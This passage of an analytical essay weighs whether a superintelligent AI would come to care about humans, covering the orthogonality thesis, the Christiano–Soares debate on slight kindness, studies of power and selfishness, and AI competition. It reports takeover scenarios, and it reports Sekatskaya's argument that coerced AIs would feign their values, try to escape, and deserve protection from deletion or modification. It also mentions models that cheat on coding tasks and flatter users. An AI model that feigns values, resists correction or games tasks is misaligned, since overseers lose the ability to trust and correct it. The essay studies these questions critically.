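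Müller and Cannon also ask why a Go-playing AI could work out that killing everyone would help it win but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that an intelligent mind avoids false conclusions as well as reaching true ones. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't believe it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the AI would be right to conclude that killing everyone isn't bad. If "bad" has some objective meaning, that still leaves the question of why the AI would care.

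People seem to change their deepest goals after reflecting on them. Häggström suggests that this happens because humans are confused about what they ultimately want and try out one goal after another. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be closer to biological drives, such as wanting to breathe or eat, which people don't reason themselves out of. Neither suggestion is quite convincing. Someone who gives up a lucrative career to care for the sick may be seeing something more clearly, not acting out of confusion, and some people starve themselves for a cause. But an AI with one clearly defined goal might lack this human ability to change goals through reflection.

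Häggström concludes that the Tall Order has some chance of being true, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He also considers an intermediate possibility that Armstrong suggested to him. If an AI's goals changed over time, they might settle at one of several stable points, so there would be fewer possible outcomes than the orthogonality thesis allows but more than one. Developers would then have to give the AI initial goals close enough to a good stable point to settle there.

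### Learning what to want

Petersen accepts much of what Bostrom says about AI but thinks that an AI with complicated goals might have to become moral to work out what those goals are. Even "maximise paperclips" is unclear about whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to clip. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the details of its own final goal.

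Petersen argues that an AI can learn to correct its own goal by seeking coherence, which means trying to make its beliefs and vague aims fit together as well as possible. Learning requires a standard of success. If the AI corrected its goal by some deeper standard, that standard would have been its real goal all along, and if it had no such standard, the change would be arbitrary. Coherence gives the AI a standard without giving it another goal.

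He argues that coherence requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. She books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and want to cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present and future selves conflict so much that she hardly counts as one person.

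For software that can copy and modify itself, there may be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen calls a series of agents linked by a shared goal a "teleological thread". An AI that wants its successors to pursue its goals should see that it is itself the successor of the humans who built it, and that their intentions help determine what its goal is. If they built it to make paperclips, they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use, which would rule out killing everyone. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, her goals also grew out of other people's. The AI would end up trying to reconcile the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is. He calls such an AI "superethical".

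The argument's last steps are the least convincing. The lines between agents may be blurred, but the agents can still be distinct, as day and night are despite dusk. An AI could also learn what its makers wanted without wanting it itself, just as adults often know what their parents hoped they would become and choose something else. For the argument to work, the AI would have to defer to its makers' intentions when its goal was unclear, and coherence alone doesn't require that. Gibbard's Caligula could fill in the details of his goal coherently by looking for worse kinds of suffering.

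Petersen also points out an exception to his argument. If someone could specify an exact paperclip, down to its alloy and dimensions, the AI would have nothing to learn about its goal and no reason to consult anyone else's. He puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be superethical at about 30 per cent. An argument with six independent steps, each 82 per cent likely, would have about the same chance of succeeding, so a reader can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

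According to Dung's summary, the moral realist Peter Railton hypothesises that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, but most of those that people could easily build might be.

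Dung replies that this confuses moral ability with moral goals. An AI could be the best moral reasoner in the world and still want only paperclips. That is a good answer if Railton means only that intelligent agents understand morality. But being responsive to someone's pain might involve caring about it, and a learner that didn't care might never become good at noticing it. Dung says that critics of the orthogonality thesis have to show that some abilities require particular final goals, and on this reading Railton is proposing such an ability. This is still a hypothesis, though, and many psychopaths, who care little about other people's pain, are capable enough to do great harm.

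Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a reward. Researchers can train systems to maximise nearly any reward very well, however pointless it is. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this kept earning points. Dung infers that skill and goals vary independently in current AI. This inference depends on the reward being the system's goal, but a system might instead learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Dung leaves open whether simple rewards could produce an AI that was good at a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only certain rewards could do this, intelligence might limit an AI's goals, though nothing yet suggests that it would limit them to moral ones.

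### An ethics of the AI's own

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what it would take for an AI to have moral views of its own rather than follow rules imposed by its designers. Lu proposes that the AI would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when they proved inconsistent, but that it would not need emotions or consciousness. Lu denies that today's language models meet these conditions but sees no good reason to think that AI will overtake humans in other abilities but not in ethics.

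Lu draws an analogy with board games. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 using rapid calculation and human advice built into its program. AlphaGo later found Go moves that taught professional players something new, and people began to say it understood the game. An AI might similarly go beyond the moral rules people gave it. Humans and AIs can both test their views against reasons and counterexamples, so Lu thinks they might agree on some moral truths, at least until AIs far surpassed humans in moral ability.

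But AlphaGo discovered new ways to win while its goal of winning stayed fixed. The analogy therefore supports the orthogonality thesis at least as well as it supports moral discovery. Lu's conditions for saying that an AI has an ethics also include the intention to do what is right, so any AI that meets them is by definition moral by its own standards. The conditions give no reason to expect that a superintelligence would meet them. One that did might act on its ethics more reliably than people do. Other desires often stop people from doing what they think is right, and Lu suggests that a superintelligence could organise its decisions so that this never happened. How it treated humans would then depend on what it thought was right.

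Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers moral realism as one of two ways an AI might naturally come to share human values. She compares morality to mathematics, where humans, AIs and aliens would all arrive at the same theorems. But she adds that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, and free agents can choose to do wrong. On her account, then, moral knowledge gives an AI a reason to behave well but doesn't guarantee that it will.

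The other way is convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they face similar conditions, and social beings might develop similar norms because they all need to cooperate. For example, any social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of one's own group. Such a rule would not protect humans if they were outside the AIs' group. Sekatskaya also says that cooperation has to remain mutually beneficial, so her argument depends on the rough equality that Hume thought justice requires.

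She then asks why an AI that had acquired a moral sense wouldn't delete it once it could. Suppose somebody invented a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward, because they care about babies now. An AI that truly identified with its concern for humans would refuse for the same reason. This is a good answer to the view that a superintelligence would naturally see kindness as a defect, but it applies only to an AI that already cares, since an AI that wanted only paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it kind.

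Sekatskaya doubts that AIs will come to identify with human values while people threaten to retrain or delete them. She expects them to treat imposed values as constraints, pretend to accept them and try to escape them. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make deleting an AI a crime and let AIs own the computers they need and their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). An AI whose existence was secure would have less reason to risk a takeover. Many AIs would also police one another, and humans would supply electricity, chips and working institutions.

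Most children learn their first moral rules partly through the threat of punishment, and many grow up to hold those rules sincerely, so coercion doesn't always prevent people from adopting values. The contract also has the same weakness as Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because it protects humans only as long as AIs need what humans supply. Sekatskaya replies that war would be an unnecessary risk even for an AI that could automate everything, but that is true only while humans or rival AIs can make war risky. Her proposed right against unwanted modification would be especially dangerous if she were wrong about a particular AI, because humans would have promised not to correct an AI that might not care about them at all. She acknowledges that the contract guarantees nothing, but she thinks permanent control is certain to fail.

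### The human record

Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, and their history seems to support both sides. Sekatskaya notes that people can extend moral concern from their tribe to all of humanity, and then to animals and perhaps to digital minds. Defenders of moral convergence can point out that arguments have helped to extend this concern. Once people accept that pain is bad for them and their families, it is hard to explain why it wouldn't be bad for strangers.

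But humans haven't become more intelligent as a species over the few thousand years in which this happened. They have accumulated knowledge, become richer and dealt more with strangers, and many excluded groups won their rights partly by fighting for them. Any of these changes could explain much of the growth in concern. Comparing individuals doesn't show a clear pattern either. Armstrong lists brilliant scientists who were humane, such as Darwin, and others who were vindictive, such as Newton, or guilty of atrocities, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. A few examples are weak evidence about averages, but they do show that highly intelligent people can have very different morals.

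The treatment of farm animals is more troubling because the gap in power resembles the one between a superintelligence and humanity. Pigs are intelligent, social animals that plainly feel pain. People kill more than a billion of them each year, often after keeping them in cramped conditions, and most people could eat something else. Many who eat pork would agree that the animals suffer and that this is bad. They know the moral arguments but are not moved enough by them, and Dung fears the same of a superintelligence.

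Humans' treatment of pigs is an imperfect guide to how a superintelligence would treat humans. People evolved to enjoy meat, and an AI would have no such appetite. Humans could also argue their case, which pigs can't do. Some people do stop eating meat after thinking about it, and someone who believes that greater intelligence leads to moral concern could say that the rest haven't thought enough or are too weak-willed to act on their conclusions. If so, a superintelligence might treat humans better than humans treat pigs. But humans show that a species can be much more intelligent than another, understand its suffering fairly well, have some sympathy for it and still use it for food on an enormous scale.

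### A morality that might not favour humans

Even if every superintelligence became moral, acting morally might not require it to spare us. Häggström discusses an example of Bostrom's in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A moral superintelligence would then want to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so it would kill us and turn our atoms into hedonium, acting out of impartial altruism and making no moral mistake.

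Müller and Cannon concede that morality might require human extinction, but they think this would undermine calling extinction a "risk". Dung similarly says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be correct ethically, but people who ask whether a superintelligence would treat them well also want to know whether they would survive.

Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe would become hedonium, but the Milky Way would be left for humans and other animals. A strict utilitarian would reject this even though about a hundred billion galaxies would remain for pleasure, because the pleasure that one galaxy could hold matters just as much when there are many others. People would have to build the compromise into the AI from the start. They could do so only if the Tall Order were false, because otherwise the AI would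 abandon the compromise when it discovered the true morality.

Other moral theories would give humans much more protection. A superintelligence that thought it wrong to kill people to benefit others would not kill humans for their atoms, however much pleasure those atoms could produce. A theory that gave extra weight to people who already exist might also protect humans, if that weight was enough to offset the greater welfare that other minds could get from the same resources. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would adopt a theory that protects humans.

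The Oxford University Press essay also suggests that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans were irrelevant, and reluctantly set us aside. It argues that only an AI that understood from the inside what it is like to suffer or fail could reliably look after people, but that such an AI would also be the kind of rational agent whose values might converge on something inhuman. Trying to build a friendly AI could then leave us worse off than building one without such understanding. That conclusion assumes both that rational agents' values converge and that they converge on something that excludes humans. An AI without such understanding could be just as dangerous, since it might never care about people.

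## Whether training could leave an AI slightly kind

Training might happen to leave an AI caring about people, even if the AI discovers no moral truth. The concern need not be strong, because under the decision rule a very small w is enough if the AI gives up little by sparing humans. In 2023, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* about how likely such slight concern is.

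Some people who don't mind AIs replacing humanity expect the AIs at least to want all kinds of minds to flourish, and the essay was about this larger hope. Soares also wants all kinds of minds to flourish, but he thinks this is a human value that AIs won't automatically acquire, any more than they will acquire a taste for vanilla ice cream. Christiano agreed that AIs won't acquire such values automatically, but he objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them for their atoms.

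### A trillionth of concern

Christiano used "kindness", for want of a better word, to mean respect for the preferences of existing weak agents. Soares renamed it "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word has too many associations. Christiano measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want.

He thinks people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way. They kill cows when they gain something by it, but not for arbitrarily small gains, and they care slightly about what the cows themselves want. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it strange to be so sure that AIs would be a million times less kind than the only highly intelligent species we know.

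Even a trillionth of an AI's resources could keep people alive. A trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that all human bodies run on, but only about a 450th of the sunlight that Earth receives. A billionth is more than twice what Earth receives, so an AI that gave humans that much could leave the planet as it is. Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

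Christiano's main argument is that a mind with many untidy preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose that an AI has n preferences that arise independently, and that each has a probability q of being kind. The probability that at least one is kind is

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If each preference has a one in a thousand chance of including some kindness, an AI with 10 preferences has about a 1 per cent chance of being at least slightly kind, and an AI with 5000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the preferences being independent. If one training process shapes all 5000, whatever keeps kindness out of one may keep it out of the rest.

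He also thinks selection would hardly act against so little kindness. Suppose an AI gives humans a trillionth of its output and reinvests the rest, while a rival reinvests everything. After the rival has doubled in size a thousand times, the kind AI will be smaller by less than a billionth. The calculation doesn't apply to an AI that has only Earth's resources, because leaving people alone would take far more than a trillionth of what it has.

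One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of some nastier human trait, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power. The commenter thought it might be better to die than to find out. The same reasoning does apply equally to cruel preferences. Christiano replied that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflicted with what humans wanted, and that he was only denying that it would be indifferent to them. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because of rapid industrialisation and conflict.

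### Whether humans are a fair sample

Humans are only one example of an intelligent species, and they may be an unusual one. Christiano considers the objection that people who generalise from themselves are like the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. He agrees that people would be making this mistake if they reasoned that their AI will probably like art because they do, since they would have picked art only because they like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, even if the species itself is not, so he thinks humans' own slight kindness is fair evidence.

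Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to about ten peculiarities. Early humans had to trade favours, for example, but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. They were usually allied with the people who lived near them, and they used empathy to understand one another. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky concluded that evolved aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind, and AIs practically none.

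Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness more likely in other kinds of minds, because they would probably have some of the same causes or similar ones. Suppose each of ten causes independently has an even chance of occurring in another species. If any one of them produces a little kindness, the chance that the species has none is only 1 in 1024. If kindness requires all ten, the chance that the species has any is 1 in 1024. Christiano thinks the first case is closer to the truth, and he sees no sign that kindness requires a special combination of causes. That seems plausible for aliens that evolved in groups. It tells us less about AIs, because several of the causes may be impossible in machine learning, so we can't assume that each has an even chance of occurring.

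Another commenter doubted that humans are as benevolent as Christiano supposes. This person hated factory farming and would have spent a large part of their own resources to end it, but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens.

### Caring about something other than people

Soares made a similar objection. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend the same money on helping fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He expects that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes, so he doubts that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. An agent may be willing to spend a millionth of its resources on weaker creatures and still spend nothing on what they want, because it prefers to spend those resources on something similar.

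There are also many ways to satisfy someone's preferences. If an AI granted everyone's wishes, only the most careful people might survive. It isn't clear whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes making it grow up. People might also agree to each of a series of changes and end up as something that would have horrified them at the start. Soares thinks an AI could work out what humans mean by being helped, but he doubts whether it would care about helping them in that sense rather than one of the many others.

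Suppose, for example, that an AI controls all the Sun's energy and devotes a billionth of it to creating satisfied minds. Leaving Earth its sunlight would use less than half of that share, or about 20 megawatts for each of eight billion people. If the AI could also run an easily satisfied artificial mind on 20 watts, it could have about a million of these minds in place of each human. An AI that wants as many satisfied minds as possible would therefore use none of this energy on humans. Making it more generous wouldn't help, because with a thousand times as much energy it would make a thousand times as many artificial minds and still keep no people.

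Christiano's definition avoids this result because it refers to agents that already exist. Creating a contented new mind does nothing for a person who wanted to go on living, so an AI that respects her preferences can't replace her with one. It would use its billionth for the people who are already here, and that would be enough. But if new minds counted equally as soon as they existed, the AI could still create so many that humans got almost nothing.

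Oliver Habryka doubted that a preference for existing beings would survive much reflection. He expects that he would eventually stop favouring creatures that happened to be alive in 2022 over possible creatures that seemed more worthy. An AI might likewise prefer some idealised version of a human to actual humans. Christiano replied that this impartiality between existing and possible beings is typical of utilitarians but rare among other people. He doesn't believe humans would lose 99 per cent of their kindness toward existing creatures if they thought for long enough.

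He also thought Soares exaggerated how hard it is to help someone. If ordinary people tried to help some creatures and found the creatures hated the proposed help, they would try something else, without needing a complete theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. Respecting others' preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives, and a helper who is afraid of doing harm can leave them alone.

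This is a good reply about humans, who mostly do stop when the beneficiary objects. An AI would stop only if its concern for people included taking their objections seriously, and Christiano's argument that some concern is likely doesn't show that the concern would include that. Soares did come to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with accidental goals would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred instead of killing them. He was still much more sceptical that it would do right by them in a way they would recognise.

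### How humans came to be nice

Whether AI training could produce kindness by a similar route depends partly on how evolution produced it. Biologists have explained helpful behaviour toward relatives by the genes that relatives share. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping can spread if

**r·b > c**

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is a half, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Early humans lived in small groups and were probably related to many of the people they met, so a general tendency to be helpful would often have benefited kin.

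Repeated interaction also favours cooperation. A third explanation, developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is that people with similar strategies tend to meet each other, because children live near their parents and people copy neighbours who do well. Suppose cooperators are rare in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0. Defectors mostly meet one another, so they average about 1. Cooperators do better than this if more than a third of their encounters are with other cooperators. If strategies cluster strongly enough, cooperation can spread even among players who never meet the same partner twice.

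AI training reproduces few of these conditions. An AI shares no genes with its trainers. If it has anything like relatives, they are its copies and the models developers build from it, which are also the systems most likely to share its strategies. Kinship and correlation therefore give AIs more reason to be nice to each other than to humans. Repeated interaction is a closer match, since an AI in training answers people's requests over and over and gets a higher reward when they approve.

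These conditions explain why evolution favoured kindness, but not how a human brain comes to be kind. Some researchers think that developers could copy the way a brain becomes kind without repeating the evolution that produced it. Genes build a brain that learns values, rather than specifying an adult's values directly, and that brain fairly reliably learns some concern for others. If researchers understood how it does this, they might be able to build an AI that learned in the same way. This is a reason to study human learning, but it isn't evidence that present training methods already work like it.

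Soares argued in an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, that pressures like those that made humans kind could easily produce something else. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. An agent could get the same benefit through a record of honesty, a mind that others can read, or a complete merger with its allies. Agents that do adopt some of their partners' goals can still differ greatly, for example in how far they adopt them, how long their patience lasts and what they count as cheating. Soares thinks a very different mind would settle these details differently, and that humans might not recognise the result as niceness.

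He gives empathy as an example. People probably use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can be painful. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to pain, or may represent humans and itself in completely different ways. The same experiences that teach a child sympathy might then teach the AI only to predict what people will do.

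An AI might also lose its kindness when it tried to resolve conflicts among its own motives. Soares imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. A person who noticed that they cared only about people they could see might decide to care about distant strangers too, but the AI might decide to stop caring about the human in front of it.

The essay also gives the main evidence on the other side, which is that sociopaths haven't taken over the population, as they should have if caring about people were merely a disadvantage. People are fairly good at spotting potential partners in a deal who don't really care about them, which suggests that real concern was sometimes the most reliable way to seem trustworthy. But if trainers judge only an AI's behaviour, it earns the same reward for acting kindly whether or not it cares. Soares is right that training therefore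 doesn't have to produce real concern. That doesn't show that pretence is more likely, though, since caring about people might be easier to learn than continually working out how to appear to care.

Christiano did find one evolutionary argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans when they weren't intelligent enough to see all the ways kindness might be a disadvantage, whereas developers will keep training AIs as the AIs become very intelligent. He thinks this difference matters only if kindness lowers an AI's reward. He agrees that an AI will stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability.

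### Learning from human writing

Much of the exchange was about minds in general, but the AIs that companies are building are unusual minds. They first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them to give answers that people find helpful and harmless. An AI made this way seems more likely to have some human concern in it than a mind with goals drawn at random.

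Christiano mentioned several of these differences himself. AIs learn by closely imitating humans, who are at least slightly kind. Being kind to humans is a good strategy for getting reward in training, and people expect AIs to seem kind. He thought 50 per cent or somewhat lower was a reasonable estimate of the chance that an AI would be slightly kind, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

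An AI can learn to predict what kind people write without becoming kind. The same training teaches it to predict what liars and murderers write, and that doesn't mean it shares their motives. It could also produce kind sentences without having any preferences about what happens to people. Later training gives more reason for hope, because it rewards the AI for its own actions as well as for predicting what others would do. But developers also train AIs to complete difficult tasks, which may favour the pursuit of power or a willingness to cheat.

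Yudkowsky expects training for kindness to produce a distorted substitute. Evolution favoured humans who found energy-rich food and had children, but their descendants eat ice cream and use condoms. An AI that learned to please its trainers might similarly want something that coincided with human welfare only during training. Christiano objects that humans have kept some kindness in conditions very different from those in which it evolved. Anyone who uses the evolution analogy needs to explain why kindness survived in humans but wouldn't survive in AIs that people had deliberately rewarded for it. The analogy does show that when conditions change, a trait can persist in a form nobody would have predicted.

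The dispute has continued since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They cite cases in which language models have cheated on programming tasks, flattered users, encouraged users' delusions or, in one case, praised Hitler, and argue that this is to be expected if training gives AIs alien drives. Critics reply that all these failings are recognisably human. The critics have a point about where the behaviour comes from, but an AI that resembled humans in this way wouldn't be much safer than an alien one. Its misbehaviour would be evidence that human writing had influenced its character, and also that it could acquire human vices as easily as human kindness.

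### Sotala's preference fulfilment hypothesis

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala proposes a way an AI might come to care about people as it learns to understand them. He argues that people constantly simulate one another. Two people about to carry a table across a room can usually tell without speaking who should take which end, because each has some idea of what the other would prefer. Shoppers likewise know how a cashier expects them to behave.

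Sotala thinks that kindness requires only this ability and a desire for the simulated person to get what they want. One of his friends used to collect dolls. He had no interest in dolls himself, but he enjoyed the thought of her finding a new one because he could imagine how pleased she would be. If she lost interest in them, he would want to know, so that he could keep wanting the right things for her.

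An AI has to model people's wishes well to follow their instructions. If Sotala is right, it will then already have most of what it needs to be kind, and making AIs more capable will also go a long way toward making them safe. This is his answer to *Niceness is unnatural*. He agrees that evolution gave humans complicated rules about when to feel kindness and when to feel envy, fear or hatred, but he thinks the kindness itself is simple and that an AI wouldn't need the other motives. He also points out that even infants, and animals in training, try to work out what others want from them.

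The addition may take little machinery, but it raises w above zero. Sotala's example includes a servant who carries a table for a despot he hates. To avoid punishment, the servant has to know what the despot wants, but he doesn't have to want the despot to have it. A more specific version of the claim, in the comments on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, is that if developers train AIs both to predict people and to do what they predict will please them, some combination of design and reward will naturally lead the AIs to value fulfilling people's preferences. That is a plausible guess, but the same training could also produce an AI that pleases people only to earn its reward.

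How much people rely on simulation is also uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* notes that even the theory's supporters don't claim that people always explain and predict each other's actions by imagining themselves in the other's place. The philosopher Jane Heal thinks people do this mainly for beliefs, desires and actions, which are rationally connected, and use general theories about people for the rest. An AI might use theory for everything and predict people much as an engineer predicts how a bridge will behave.

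Sotala acknowledges that having similar minds helps humans understand one another. But he replies that language models seem to simulate people reasonably well despite their very different design, and that some autistic people learn to understand others very well by working out explicitly what motivates them. These examples support his claim that an AI could understand humans without being built like one. They also weaken the argument that the AI would care about humans, because an explicit model of someone's motives may involve no shared feeling.

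The goal of fulfilling people's preferences could also go wrong in a powerful AI. An AI that aimed to give people whatever they preferred at the time could change them to prefer things that were easy to provide. If it aimed to fulfil the preferences they have now, it might prevent them from ever changing their minds. A weak AI with either goal would mostly behave like a kind one, so its developers might reward it without noticing the difference. When a commenter raised this problem, Sotala replied that real niceness would take into account people's wish for their preferences to keep developing.

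His essay ends with a different worry, that an AI might learn to care about the preferences of only one person or group, perhaps in the way children first attach to their caregivers. It could then be sincerely kind to those people while imposing their wishes on everyone else.

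## Whether kindness would last once the AI was far stronger

An AI that came to care about people during training would have done so while they could still correct it or switch it off. Once they couldn't, its kindness might not last. Power might change its values. Or it might have had selfish values all along, which made no difference until it had the power to act on them. Or it might remain kind but lose out to rival AIs that used none of their resources to help people.

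### Experiments on power and selfishness

The best evidence on whether power changes values or reveals them comes from humans. Watching politicians can't show which it does, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek office. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) therefore assigned power at random. Their first experiment recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers, who were in the same room but had no say. Economists call this a dictator game.

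By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could accept this, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take another 50 points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and made the follower lose 180. Some had three followers instead of one. The table gives the probability, estimated by the researchers' statistical model, that a leader chose a selfish option.

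| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower** | 39% | 59% |
| **Three followers** | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked the participants what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option, which the researchers told the leaders. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each, and 72 of them, chosen at random, received extra followers and later the fourth option. Selfish choices were most common among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored well on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

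The researchers explain this with a model in which a leader's satisfaction is

**own payoff − θ × (amount taken beyond what the social norm allows)**

Here θ is the discomfort a leader feels for each unit taken beyond the norm, and by assumption it falls as power rises. If an AI were like this, its concern for human welfare (w in the decision rule) would shrink as it grew stronger.

But the powerful leaders also faced different choices. A leader who would give up at most 100 points to avoid breaking the norm will refuse to break it for 50 points and agree to break it for 150, though her conscience is the same. Having more followers also changed the choice. The followers' total loss was always six-fifths of the leader's gain, so three followers shared a loss that would otherwise have fallen on one, which may have made it seem less serious. So the first experiment may show only what people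 were already willing to do when the temptation was greater.

Other research suggests that power partly reveals existing differences. Bendahan and colleagues cite a study by DeCelles and others in which power led to more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral mattered less to how they saw themselves. But some researchers think power changes people too. Mead (2018) proposed that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic, especially by making them feel entitled to more than others, and expected the effect to be strongest in people with high testosterone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reports that the study linked higher testosterone to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

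However, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that on average power made no significant difference to how much people helped, gave or cooperated. In each experiment, researchers had temporarily made some people feel powerful, often just by asking them to remember a time when they had power. In the 29 results from experiments that put people in positions of power, as Bendahan's did, powerful people were 0.10 standard deviations less generous, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.35 less generous to 0.15 more.

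Zhu and colleagues found that power made people more generous by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see what they did. When others couldn't see, it made them less generous by 0.37, though the confidence interval just includes zero. These estimates rest on only 10 and 13 results, respectively. The data also seem to contain errors, since several of the listed effects are negative while their confidence intervals are entirely positive. Research on social class shows a similar but much weaker pattern. According to PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis*, the correlation between class and helpful behaviour was 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. If powerful people behave well mainly to protect their reputations, that is a reason to worry about an AI that no longer needs anyone's approval.

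### Whether an AI would respond to power as people do

Some causes of corruption may be unique to humans. An AI has no testosterone, and it may not care about status. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* describes two studies, of 78 and 142 people, in which powerful people helped others less if they lacked status. An AI that didn't care what others thought of it wouldn't resent low status. Evolution may also have favoured people who exploited power, because they could raise more children, and an AI need not have gone through anything similar. But an AI that learns from human writing reads about many rulers who became cruel, and might learn to behave like them. Arvan's worry that human-like AIs would inherit human selfishness applies here too.

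The experiments also involved very little power. Leaders in the first one were students who earned between about $12 and $21 for fifteen minutes' work, and their power ended with the experiment. It would be rash to infer from this how anyone would behave if nobody could ever stop them, whether the results suggested that power corrupts or that it is harmless.

The possibility that power reveals existing values doesn't depend on biology, so it applies to AI more directly. An AI might like people but like proving theorems much more. While it is weak, it could gain at most a few minutes of computing time by neglecting people, so it is always helpful. Once it could turn cities into computers, the same preferences might lead it to do so. Its developers would have seen thousands of kind acts without learning how much mathematics would outweigh a human life in its preferences. Power could also reveal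 that an AI was kinder than anyone had realised, if people had previously prevented it from helping as much as it wanted to.

### Competition with less scrupulous AIs

A kind AI far stronger than humanity could still have rivals as strong as itself. If those rivals grew faster because they spent nothing on people, they might eventually control nearly everything, even though no individual AI had become less kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this danger in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*

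Carlsmith thinks human workers will be unable to compete with advanced AI, but this doesn't mean human values will lose. People might have AIs work for what they value, much as a parent uses a hired security guard's strength to protect her children. He also sets aside races that leave everyone worse off. For example, two civilisations might use up vast resources rushing to settle the universe, although both would rather go slowly. He is fairly optimistic that they would agree to slow down, since both would gain from it.

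He is more worried about competition that puts good values at a disadvantage. The usual reason for not worrying is the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from Christiano for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser would, and needs to act differently only when using them.

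How much this matters depends on how far kindness slows an AI's growth. If it costs the AI a fraction k of its growth in each period, then after n periods the AI's size compared with an otherwise identical rival's is

**(1 − k)ⁿ**

Suppose a kind AI spends a fraction k of its resources on kindness each period, while its rival spends nothing on it. If k is a trillionth, as in Christiano's calculation about slight kindness, the kind AI falls behind by a negligible amount. If k is 1 per cent, it has less than 1 per cent of its rival's size after 500 periods. The strategy-stealing assumption implies that k can be close to zero, because the kind AI can put off its spending until the race is over. Waiting works if the AI wants to create happy minds in the distant future, but an AI that cares about people who are already alive has to keep them alive during the race.

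Carlsmith's main example of how the assumption could fail is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn everything there to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. If the journey takes 100 million years, it arrives about a million years ahead of a rival that wanted to keep the first galaxy for something else. Even a paperclip maximiser would agree to a ban on such waste, but a locust wouldn't, because consuming resources is all it wants. He mentions other ways in which an agent with good values might be at a disadvantage:

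- It may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when its rivals don't.
- It may have to protect fragile humans, whom its enemies could threaten.
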